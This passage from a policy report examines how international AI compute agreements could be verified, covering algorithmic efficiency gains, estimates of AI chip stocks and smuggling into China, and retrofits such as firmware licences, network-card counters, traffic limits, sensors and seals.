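Researchers disagree about how far the acceleration would go. Ho expects the need for training compute to hold it back, but gives roughly a 15 percent chance that full automation would bring five orders of magnitude of progress within a year. By the formula above, a single H100 could then do what 100,000 could do a year earlier. Phil Trammell argues in a report for Epoch AI that the difficulty of dividing work among millions of virtual researchers and combining their results could delay such a leap. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent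 an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow the acceleration without stopping it.

This research can run on covered chips, which makes verification harder. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models. Inspectors might confirm that a declared cluster is running a model and not training one, without knowing that the model is designing a better training method for a hidden site. Scher and colleagues want a halt before AI can automate much of its own development, partly because an agreement would otherwise need more intrusive controls on how people use models.

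### When it helps that the frontier moves too

Better methods also help those who have the most compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget produces a better model. A developer with a large budget therefore stays ahead, even as developers with smaller budgets reach its earlier level of performance.

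Aarne and Petrie use this to answer the objection that better algorithms will make compute agreements useless. They argue that the parties with the most compute will still have the most capable models and can use them to build defences against weaker ones. An agreement would then only have to govern the most capable models at any given time, rather than enforce a fixed limit on capability forever.

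The argument works well for a balance of power. If both sides have the same methods, the improvement cancels out, and 100,000 hidden H100e still add 5 percent to 2 million declared ones. But equal methods are a strong assumption. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers have become reluctant to publish their advances, so new methods spread mostly through leaks, parallel discovery and staff who change employers. A secret method that doubles a state's efficiency has the same effect as doubling its chips, and hardware inspections would not reveal it.

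For safety rules, how well a leader's better model can protect against a violator's weaker one depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, the leader's model might find and repair security holes before the violator's model can exploit them. In biology, the attacker may have the advantage, since even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one designed. In that case, the leader's head start gives little more than time to prepare.

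The argument fails if the aim is a fixed ceiling on capability. A halt holds the leaders where they are, so the performance effect no longer helps them, but the access effect still helps anyone who cheats. Pilz and colleagues describe this pattern for tasks with a natural ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where leaders can hardly improve and smaller developers catch up. They were not writing about treaties, but the same logic applies. Suppose the declared side has 2 million H100e and stays at the level those chips could reach when the halt began. A violator with 50,000 H100e needs a 40-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency to catch up, which takes about 3.4 years if efficiency triples each year and about 9 years if it grows 1.5-fold. After that, the violator's model is more capable than any that those who kept the agreement can use for defense.

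Under a cap on training FLOP, developers can legally train better models each year as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves after three years what took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. Breaking the cap still takes as many hidden chips as before, because better algorithms do not change how many operations a chip performs.

### Lowering the limits or restricting research

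An agreement could lower its limits as methods improve. Using the threefold estimate, Scher and colleagues point out that the monitoring threshold for clusters would also have to fall by a factor of three each year. In their draft, it starts at 16 H100e, so it would drop to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than a single H100 after three. Monitoring would eventually extend to ordinary consumer computers, which they consider undesirable and possibly unworkable.

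They therefore propose restricting the research itself. Their draft prohibits work that advances general AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification, but exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs (10^22 to 10^24 FLOP) use only known methods, since an unfamiliar technique would suggest secret research.

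That check covers only declared runs. If two thirds of past innovations needed fewer than 16 H100s, most of the forbidden work could run on clusters that the draft does not monitor, and the ban would depend on watching people. The ban would weaken as AI systems take over more of the research. It would also have to hold continuously, because progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equal to about two years' progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold at the scale of 2017.

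Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body track the state of the art while the parties renegotiate the limits. The parties would tighten the cap on clusters without the mechanism if small clusters proved more dangerous than expected, and relax it if defences improved. Owners would also have to register even fairly weak data-centre chips from the start, since a register costs little and makes it easier to extend oversight later. But every tightening needs consensus, so a state that gains from its uncovered chips can block it. A treaty could avoid this by lowering the limits automatically each year unless the parties agree to suspend the cut. They would still have to settle on a rate, and the evidence does not yet show whether it should be 1.5-fold or tenfold.

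## Counting the AI chips that already exist

An assessor has to know how many chips a state has before judging how many it could hide. There is no public register of AI chips, so researchers estimate the number from company accounts, customs records and the power use of data centres. These estimates can be wrong by a million H100e, so they cannot rule out the hidden stocks of tens of thousands or fewer that could defeat a halt or a cap. They are still useful for judging how many chips an agreement would have to deal with, and inspectors can compare them with a state's own declaration.

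### Revenue, power, sites and demand

Most counts start from sales revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter but not how many chips it sold. Epoch AI uses what the company tells investors to split that revenue among chip models, then divides each model's revenue by its average price. For example, $10 billion of H100 sales at $25,000 each would be 400,000 chips. The main weakness of this method is the price estimate, because reported H100 prices range from about $20,000 to $40,000, and some include parts of the server.

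Nvidia's shipment figures provide one good check on Epoch AI's model. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, called Blackwell, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell figure was 15 percent too low, which is a small error for an outside estimate. But a Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the 460,000 uncounted chips come to more than a million H100e.

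Other makers' chips are harder to count. Google does not disclose how many of its own AI chips, called TPUs, it has. Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which handles the chips' physical design and orders their production, and divides that by a likely price per chip. For Huawei, it relies on analysts' figures. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its 90 percent intervals span about a factor of two, and its Nvidia estimates are the most reliable. For the third quarter of 2024, it estimates sales of the H100 and the closely related H200 at 791,000, with an interval of 676,000 to 930,000. For Huawei's Ascend 910C, it gives 12,500, with an interval of 6,250 to 25,000, and warns against taking even that range too literally.

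Some companies disclose their power capacity instead of how many chips they have. OpenAI said it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted into 1.7 million H100e using the specifications of the Nvidia chips OpenAI probably had. OpenAI's reported $16 billion in cloud computing spending that year implies a similar number. Companies volunteer these figures to show investors that they are growing, and could stop if an agreement gave them a reason to make their computing capacity look small.

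Analysts can apply the same conversion to a site they have found in satellite images or electricity records. Epoch AI estimates that the chips' rated power is only about half of what an AI data centre draws. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so a 100-megawatt site could hold about 71,000 of them. Analysts also need to know which chips are inside, because the same site filled with Ascend 910Cs, which compute less per watt, would have only about 55,000 H100e.

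Site counts also miss most of the world's chips. In July 2026, Epoch AI's database listed more than 60 very large sites, some still under construction, with about 12 million H100e, or 27 percent of the world's AI compute (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Three of the top 60 were in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures in an Epoch AI dataset on clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

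Researchers can also estimate how many chips a country has from how much compute its known models need for training and for serving users. At OpenAI's very rough ratio of 1,000 users per chip, a chatbot with 300 million users implies 300,000 H100e. This method includes smuggled chips, which no chipmaker's accounts would show as Chinese. It cannot detect chips that sit idle or do unannounced work, which are the ones that most worry a verifier.

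### Who makes, owns and hosts the chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and its related datasets. Where these sources give only a share of the total, the table's H100e figure is that share of 20 million.

| Counted by | Group | Share of world total | H100e at the end of 2025 |
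|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Nvidia | over 60% | over 12 million |
| Maker | Google (TPUs) | about 20% | almost 4 million (3.1–4.5 million) |
| Maker | Amazon (Trainium2 only) | at least 7% | at least 1.35 million |
| Maker | Huawei | about 3.5% | 700,000 |
| Owner | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% | 14 million |
| Owner | Google alone | 25% | 5 million |
| Owner | Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | just over 5% | 1 million |

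The five American companies' share of the world total has risen from 63 percent at the start of 2024 to 71 percent, according to Epoch AI. This concentration would help an inspector in the United States, who could reach most of the country's chips through a few firms. But the other 29 percent, almost 6 million H100e, is spread across smaller cloud companies, AI developers, Chinese firms and many others.

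Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), so customs records can be used to trace where they end up. By this method, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute was 78 percent. These figures measure where compute is located, unlike the 71 percent in the table, which is the share owned by the five companies, whose data centres are in many countries.

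何 reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, a larger share than it has of compute, because it relies more on weaker chips. Since inspectors have to check individual chips, they would have nearly twice as much work in China as its share of compute suggests.

The total has grown a lot since the end of 2025. Makers had shipped about 12 million H100e by mid-2025, and capacity grew 2.6-fold over the following year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). That puts the total at roughly 31 million by mid-2026. New capacity per quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If that held, the total would be near 50 million by the end of 2026. Liang's site figures imply a higher total of 44 million by July, perhaps because they include unfinished buildings.

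Bookkeeping errors alone can throw off a count of the world's AI chips by as much as a country's holdings. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had overstated the world total by about 1 million H100 equivalents because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category. At the time, its estimate for all Chinese owners combined was the same size.

### How much compute China has

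China gets its compute by importing chips legally, making them, smuggling them and renting them abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates the total from all four sources at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers only chips inside China.

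| Origin | ChinaTalk (H100e) | Epoch AI (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 (395,000–570,000) | about 1.2 million, including Chinese-made chips |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 (560,000–1.1 million) | in the figure above |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| Total inside China | 1.8 million | 1.9 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million (600,000–1.8 million) | not counted |

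The totals for chips inside China agree closely, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk took its figures for Nvidia's and Huawei's chips from Epoch AI, and both smuggling estimates build on the same earlier study. A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, provides better support. He worked from the demand side and also reached about 2.8 million, and the two writers compared notes only after they had finished. Still, two estimates this uncertain can agree by chance, and ChinaTalk is confident only that its number is right within an order of magnitude.

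A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that gave the country's AI compute as 1.59 × 10^21 operations per second at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, slightly below both totals for chips inside China. If it is for 8-bit operations, it equals about 800,000 H100e.

H100e are also a poor measure of what these chips can do. The H20, which Nvidia designed to satisfy US export rules, has about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of an H200 but high memory bandwidth. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e, but ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. The usual count therefore understates China's capacity to run models, which matters if an agreement restricts their use as well as their training. The count may also overstate what Huawei's chips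 contribute, because outsiders have not established whether those chips perform as advertised.

### Estimating smuggled chips

Smugglers have to divert chips from a legal supply chain and then sell them to buyers in China. Epoch AI therefore estimates the total twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale.

Epoch AI bases its diversion estimate on indictments and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of that total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.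 Epoch AI lowers the total for both reasons, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives an estimate of 530,000 H100e with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

That interval is wide mainly because the available evidence does not establish the detection rate, the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, though a footnote to the same report gives 10 to 60. It bases the median partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators who catch a repeat offender also uncover earlier offences. If 130,000 H100e from the known cases reached China, a detection rate of 25 percent would imply 520,000 in total, 10 percent would imply 1.3 million, and 80 percent would imply about 160,000.

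Epoch AI calculates the resale estimate by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each typically selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States had banned the H20 and one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. It then adds roughly a fifth for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

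Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion, and gets 660,000 H100e through 2025 (290,000 to 1.6 million). Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent. They may not be, because both estimates rest on what prosecutors and journalists happened to find. Dealers in China are fairly easy to find, since selling the chips is legal there and they want customers. But a government that bought chips for a secret cluster through its own front companies would leave far less evidence for either estimate.

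Earlier estimates are lower, though well inside the interval. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with an interval of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk counted these as 140,000 H100e and added 312,000 for 2025. Epoch AI estimates 159,000 H100e for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. Much of the difference comes from the assumed mix of chips, because Epoch AI thinks Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. A single case can also change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 until the Supermicro indictment became public.

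Trade records provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports (Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). If the $3.2 billion difference bought as much capacity per dollar as in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100e reached China through Malaysia alone.

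### What the counts leave out

Ownership figures do not show where a chip is or who uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them and does not record their location. Datasets of clusters do record location, but Pilz and colleagues point out that many clusters can be used remotely, so the users may be in another country. An agreement needs to cover owner, location and user because the owner would have to declare the chip, the host country would have to admit inspectors, and a customer elsewhere might be running the forbidden job.

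The capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad is the largest item in ChinaTalk's total and the least certain. Much of it is in Southeast Asia, including a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use it for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over that distance. One reader objected that distance is no barrier to training, which seems right because chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the site. The reader saw Chinese restrictions on exporting user data as a bigger obstacle. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover these chips only if it applied to the companies that own them or if the host countries joined.

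Epoch AI also leaves out gaming graphics cards, which some AI developers use, and weaker data-centre chips such as Nvidia's L40. These chips make little difference to a frontier-scale total, but they matter under MIRI's draft treaty, which would require monitoring of even small clusters. The count also omits finished chips that makers have not sold and any dies and memory that a state has stored for later assembly.

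Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, because server makers and data-centre operators need months to assemble and install them. The other 4 to 8 million are 50 to 100 times what a violator would need to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in a year. These statistics don't distinguish chips waiting to be installed from chips that somebody is hiding.

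Outsiders would also find it hard to check the United States, because the interval for Google's TPUs alone is slightly wider than the one for all the chips smuggled into China.

### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

Suppose every new chip after a certain date carries a mechanism the parties trust. The share of older chips without the mechanism then shrinks as new chips are added. If the total stock grows by a factor of g each year and no old chips fail, the old chips' share after t years is 1/g^t.

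| Yearly growth of the stock | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (as in 2025) | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 2.6-fold (year to mid-2026) | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 1.3-fold | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| No growth | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If makers had simply kept selling 13 million H100e a year, as they did in 2025, the stock would be growing about 1.3-fold a year by the third year. An agreement that restricts training would also remove much of the reason to buy chips, so the stock would grow more slowly and the old chips' share would fall more slowly. Under a complete freeze on capacity, that share would fall only as owners replaced broken chips.

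Dilution helps an agreement about the balance of power but not a halt or a cap, because new chips don't reduce the absolute amount of old compute. If the total stock tripled every year for three years, 20 million old H100e would be about 4 percent of 540 million, but all 20 million would still exist. That number falls only when chips wear out or somebody removes them.

Nobody outside the industry knows how fast AI chips wear out. Epoch AI considers a life of three to six years likely but says the exact figures are controversial, and it does not subtract retired chips from its totals. Service life also differs from failure rate because operators retire working chips when newer ones are cheaper to run, and a state that wanted uncovered compute would keep those chips. If breakage alone explained the three to six years, roughly a sixth to a third of the chips would fail each year. The table applies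 those rates to the chips each country had at the end of 2025, about 1.9 million H100e in China and 14 million in the United States.

| Yearly failures | China after three years | China falls below 100,000 | United States after three years | United States falls below 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 560,000 | after 7 years | 4.1 million | after 12 years |
| One sixth | 1.1 million | after 16 years | 8.1 million | after 27 years |

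Smuggled chips might fail sooner because Nvidia does not service them, although ChinaTalk is unsure how well other engineers can repair them. Chips in storage would probably last longer than the table suggests. Even at the faster failure rate, better algorithms would probably make up for the lost chips.

The starting date matters more than how quickly chips wear out. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, each year of delay before all new chips carry the mechanism multiplies the stock of chips without it by 2.6. A stock of 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 would reach about 340 million by the end of 2028. Growth may well slow before then, since spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, as Epoch AI notes. But if it continued, a crude mechanism on every chip made from 2027 would be more useful than a perfect one introduced in 2029. Even if owners broke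 half of the crude devices, about 195 million H100e would be uncontrolled at the end of 2028, compared with all 340 million if the mechanism were delayed until 2029.

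## Adding verification and licensing to chips already in use

As new chips are added, old ones become a smaller share of the total but remain in use, so a halt or a cap has to deal with them too. Retrofits range from a software update that takes minutes per server to a recall of whole machines. The simpler retrofits could be ready within a year, but they depend on security features that manufacturers built to stop thieves and hackers rather than governments.

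### Location reports

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence shows how much software alone can verify. A data-centre operator installs a small program on each server, which sends Nvidia readings of the chips' temperature, power use and errors. According to Nvidia, the program can also collect firmware measurements that each chip signs with its own key. An Nvidia service compares these measurements with expected values, once a day or on request, and returns a pass or a fail. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the tool can also use signal delays to estimate which country a chip is in.

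The tool is free and needs only the operator's cooperation. Passing its check shows that a genuine chip with unaltered firmware responded from roughly the expected location, but not whether the chip was training a model or serving one. When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it stressed that the software agent reads data and cannot change a chip's settings. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, this means Nvidia could not switch off a smuggled chip that turned up in China.

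The evidence is weaker for older chips. The tool monitors Hopper chips, the generation of the H100, but without attestation, so an operator's report about an H100 carries no signed proof of which chip it came from. The A100, which preceded the H100, is not on Nvidia's list. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) points out that Nvidia has not said whether foreign neoclouds must enrol equipment they already own. The 100,000 chips in the system are about 1.4 percent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped outside China by late 2025. Martin reports that Nvidia also checks customers' sites after delivery.

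A signed reply proves little if someone has copied the key, because a decoy can then answer while the real chip is elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying each chip by tiny physical differences from manufacturing. The verifier sends a random number, which a program uses to start a race between the chip's processing units. The order in which they reach a shared counter differs from chip to chip. The verifier compares the result with earlier recordings from the same chip and times the reply.

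Tee and Happel tried this on 24 H200s, also Hopper chips, rented from a cloud provider. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs always did. The method needs no new hardware, so it could help with older chips, though inspectors would first have to record each chip's fingerprint in person. But 24 chips is a small sample, and Tee and Happel have not yet established whether fingerprints survive transport or changes in temperature. Timing is also a difficulty, because a run takes about 2.9 seconds and a variation of 1 percent is 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel more than 4,000 kilometres and back.

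### Renewable licences

A licence restricts the chip instead of reporting on it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version of "offline licensing" that a firmware update could add to chips already sold. The regulator signs a small file containing the chip's identification number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that time the chip's work. When the chip starts, its firmware checks that the signature is valid, that the file belongs to this chip and that the licence number is higher than any it has used. It then records the number and counts down the cycles. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, about a week's work for a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

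For this to work, the chip must reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. It must also reject older signed versions, because otherwise an owner could reinstall one without licensing. Finally, it needs protected memory to record which licences have been used. Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 lists both firmware protections, and Petrie infers that the chip must have some protected memory too. It is unclear how much of that memory is free, but Petrie guesses tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence used one bit and the memory had to last five years, licences would have to run for at least 18 days with 100 bits, or two months with 30.

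Shorter licences allow a faster response when a state withdraws from an agreement, because the state can keep using its chips until their current licences expire, and longer if it has saved unused ones. Petrie suggests issuing a new licence only after the chip has sent signed proof that it used the last one. Alternatively, the chip could generate a fresh request each time it starts, which avoids the need for memory but complicates the system.

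Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, with deployment possible within a year. Nvidia probably did something harder in 2021, when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips, which required distinguishing one kind of work from another. But chips accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, and Nvidia is opposed. It said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Petrie hoped that manufacturers would agree in return for access to markets that export controls had closed. Without such a bargain, a government would have to order the update.

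Owners would also have to install it. Petrie proposes making installation a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty. Neither condition would persuade someone holding smuggled chips, which Nvidia does not service.

Deciding who signs licences is much harder between rival states. Petrie suggests that each licence could need several regulators' signatures, so that no government can license itself. But if the United States and China are the only parties, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. Whoever holds the manufacturer's key can also produce firmware without the licence check. Nvidia is subject to American law, so the Chinese government would get little assurance about licensed chips in Texas. It would also suspect that the licensing update had put a hidden switch in its own chips.

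### Differences between chip generations

Manufacturers publish little about the security of AI chips, Petrie notes, and what they do publish is mostly about Nvidia's.

| Chip | Known features for a software retrofit | Fleet Intelligence | Who signs firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Predates Nvidia's confidential computing | Not supported | Nvidia |
| H100 | Signed firmware, refusal of older versions, confidential computing | Monitoring only | Nvidia |
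| Blackwell | Confidential computing with attestation | Monitoring and attestation | Nvidia |
| Google TPU | Google would have to disclose them | Not supported | Google |
| Huawei Ascend | Huawei would have to disclose them | Not supported | Huawei |

The H100 can produce attestation through confidential computing. Fleet Intelligence does not use this capability, but other software might. For the A100, the designer of an agreement should probably plan on inspection or added devices.

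Nvidia's chips made up a little over 60 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so even an update that worked on every Nvidia chip would leave out more than a third. Google could quickly update the TPUs in its own data centres, but the Chinese government would have to trust Google's signature on the update, just as the US government would have to trust Huawei's signature on updates to Huawei chips.

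### Why a state is harder to bind than a company

A company that rents out chips has good reasons not to tamper with a software mechanism. It relies on Nvidia for repairs and new chips, its employees might report it, and it would gain little from defeating the mechanism on a handful of chips. A government, however, can put the chips in a guarded building and forbid the staff to talk. It can also spend years developing an attack and then use it on thousands of chips.

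Software and firmware mechanisms depend on secrets inside the chip, which a well-equipped laboratory may be able to extract or bypass. Tee and Happel cite Nvidia documentation showing that the company's confidential computing is not designed to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Petrie and Aarne think that such software may be secure enough for regulation within one country, where a large effort to break it would be hard to hide, but probably not secure enough to stop a sophisticated actor with unrestricted physical access. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also treats strong protection against tampering as essential, possibly strong enough to resist state attackers.

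Petrie defends firmware licences on the grounds that physical attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes similar measures with the same aim of reducing the number of smuggled chips that work, not achieving perfect security. Any such reduction helps export controls, but a treaty needs the number of chips that escape control to stay below a threshold. If a state with 2 million licensed H100e can bypass the licences on 5 percent of them, it has 100,000 unrestricted H100e, enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about ten months.

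### Devices inside the server

A separate device that both sides have vetted would reduce this dependence on the chip and its maker. The easiest part to replace is the management module, a small computer that servers use to control their hardware. In some newer servers it is a plug-in card, so technicians can swap it without changing the motherboard. Petrie and Aarne note that it already has access to readings such as power use and might be able to read the AI chip's memory. However, data travelling between chips does not pass through it, which makes its readings easier to falsify.

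A device in a spare expansion slot could also read the memory, since Nvidia allows other companies' hardware to do this. It could take snapshots and compare them with the work the owner has declared. But Nvidia's confidential computing, as Petrie and Aarne described it in 2025, blocks such access, so an operator could not combine the two retrofits on one chip unless Nvidia changed that.

Petrie and Aarne prefer to replace the network card, which connects a chip to the rest of the cluster, because a large training run has to send data through it. A modified card could encrypt the data so that only approved chips can read it. They estimate that this would take computing power equal to roughly 0.5 percent of an H100's. The card could also count the operations (FLOP) that chips perform. Each card would keep a list of how much work every chip had contributed and send the list along with the data.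 A card receiving data would compare the incoming list with its own and keep the higher figure for each chip, which avoids counting the same work twice. For a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

An owner might still try to disguise one long training run as several short ones. To prevent this, the cards could accept unexplained data from outside only after a delay. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a delay of three months, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about two and a half years.

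The network card does not detect data that chips exchange over their own faster links. These links connect eight chips in an H100 server and 72 Blackwell chips (about 180 H100e) in Nvidia's NVL72 rack. One rack could perform 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP in a year without sending anything through the network cards. That would matter little under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but it would exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24.

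Both sides also need reason to trust the device. They could publish its design, choose finished devices at random and compare scans of them with the design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using processors from several makers, with three processors voting on each result. The processor can be fairly small, since one with about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power could recheck samples of the chip's work.

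Amazon already replaces the network cards in its NVL72 systems with its own, so the swap is feasible. But other large cloud companies have built their networks around custom hardware that would be costly to change. Petrie and Aarne budget $10 million to $100 million to develop a system with a network card, an enclosure and automatic checks. Their estimates for the parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years. Deployment would take two to four years if the system fits easily into existing servers, and would otherwise have to wait for new chips.

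Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic and think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. A proposal from IFP, a Washington think tank, budgets three years and about $30 million for a mature prototype, intended mainly for new chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, has drafted a complete retrofit design for rival states and invites engineers to point out mistakes, which suggests the work is still at an early stage.

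### Limiting and recording traffic

An agreement could restrict the connections between groups of servers instead of changing every server. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising. Inspectors would divide a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a slow link to everything else. The slow link would carry the text a model produces for users but not the data that groups must exchange to train a model together. The method requires only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code, but inspectors would have to watch the cabling.

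Suppose a group of 128 chips serves a model with a trillion parameters and produces 128,000 words or word fragments a second. That text takes up about half a megabyte a second. In ordinary training, each group would have to share about 2 terabytes of corrections to the model after every step. Over a link limited to half a megabyte a second, a single exchange would take more than six weeks. Training methods that compress the corrections would weaken the restriction. Compressing them a thousandfold would cut each exchange to about an hour.

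A group of 128 H100s can also train a model on its own, reaching 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months. Groups of this size therefore suit a cap of 10^26 FLOP better than the lower cap in MIRI's draft. The site could also send a hidden cluster training data or graded attempts for reinforcement learning, since these are mostly text and small enough for the slow link. Loading a new model over that link would take honest owners weeks, so inspectors would have to supervise a faster route for updates.

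*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording devices on every link between a data centre and the outside world. These would make it harder to get the results of a hidden workload out, though they would not directly prevent the workload itself. They would help prevent a state from removing a trained model, which may take up a terabyte. They would help less if the state uses the model inside the building, or if the result is a better training method that fits on a page. The design also assumes that someone else searches the building for secret transmitters.

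### Sensors and a shared cluster

Baker and colleagues propose checking whether declared work accounts for everything a site could have computed. Inspectors estimate the total computation from power use, which sensors outside the chips record. The owner declares the jobs that make up this total, and inspectors rerun samples of them on a small cluster that both sides guard. If the results match and the declared jobs account for the total, the site had no capacity left for a large hidden run. The owner's secrets stay inside the shared cluster, and the method needs no special features in the chips and no help from their maker.

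However, declared jobs may run less efficiently than they could, which leaves room for undeclared work. If an owner declares jobs that run at 30 percent utilisation when the same chips could reach 40 percent, a quarter of the chip time is unaccounted for. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that is equivalent to the full use of 25,000 chips. The unsolved problems that Baker and colleagues list include estimating the best achievable utilisation and detecting jobs that an owner has designed to fool a partial rerun.

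Sensors might also show directly what kind of work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this on an H200, using measuring equipment from the company Amodo Design. The recordings include training sessions hidden in work declared as serving a model. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to classify workloads from power use alone, because a state could shape its workload to look innocent. They think it might work if inspectors had temporary access to the owner's code to learn what its normal jobs look like.

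### Cameras, seals and enclosures

Cameras and seals work with any chip. Inspectors count the chips, note their serial numbers, seal the servers and watch the exits. On later visits, they check the seals and recount the chips. Scher and Thiergart believe this could start immediately if the state lets inspectors in. These checks show whether the chips have stayed in place, but not what they compute.

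Most data centres already have cameras, and nuclear inspectors have long experience with seals. Someone with enough skill can apparently open some Cold War seals without leaving a trace, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could do this to a large share of a data centre's servers unnoticed. They estimate that adapting such monitoring methods to AI servers would take 2 to 10 person-years, with usable results in one to three years.

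A sealed enclosure around a server or rack would protect any device inside it, but AI chips are difficult to enclose because a single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat. Air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's wall to cool them. A retrofitted enclosure could use circuits that hold a strong electric charge to destroy the chips when someone opens it. The microscopic fuses proposed for flexHEG can't be added to existing chips because they have to be part of the chip from the start.

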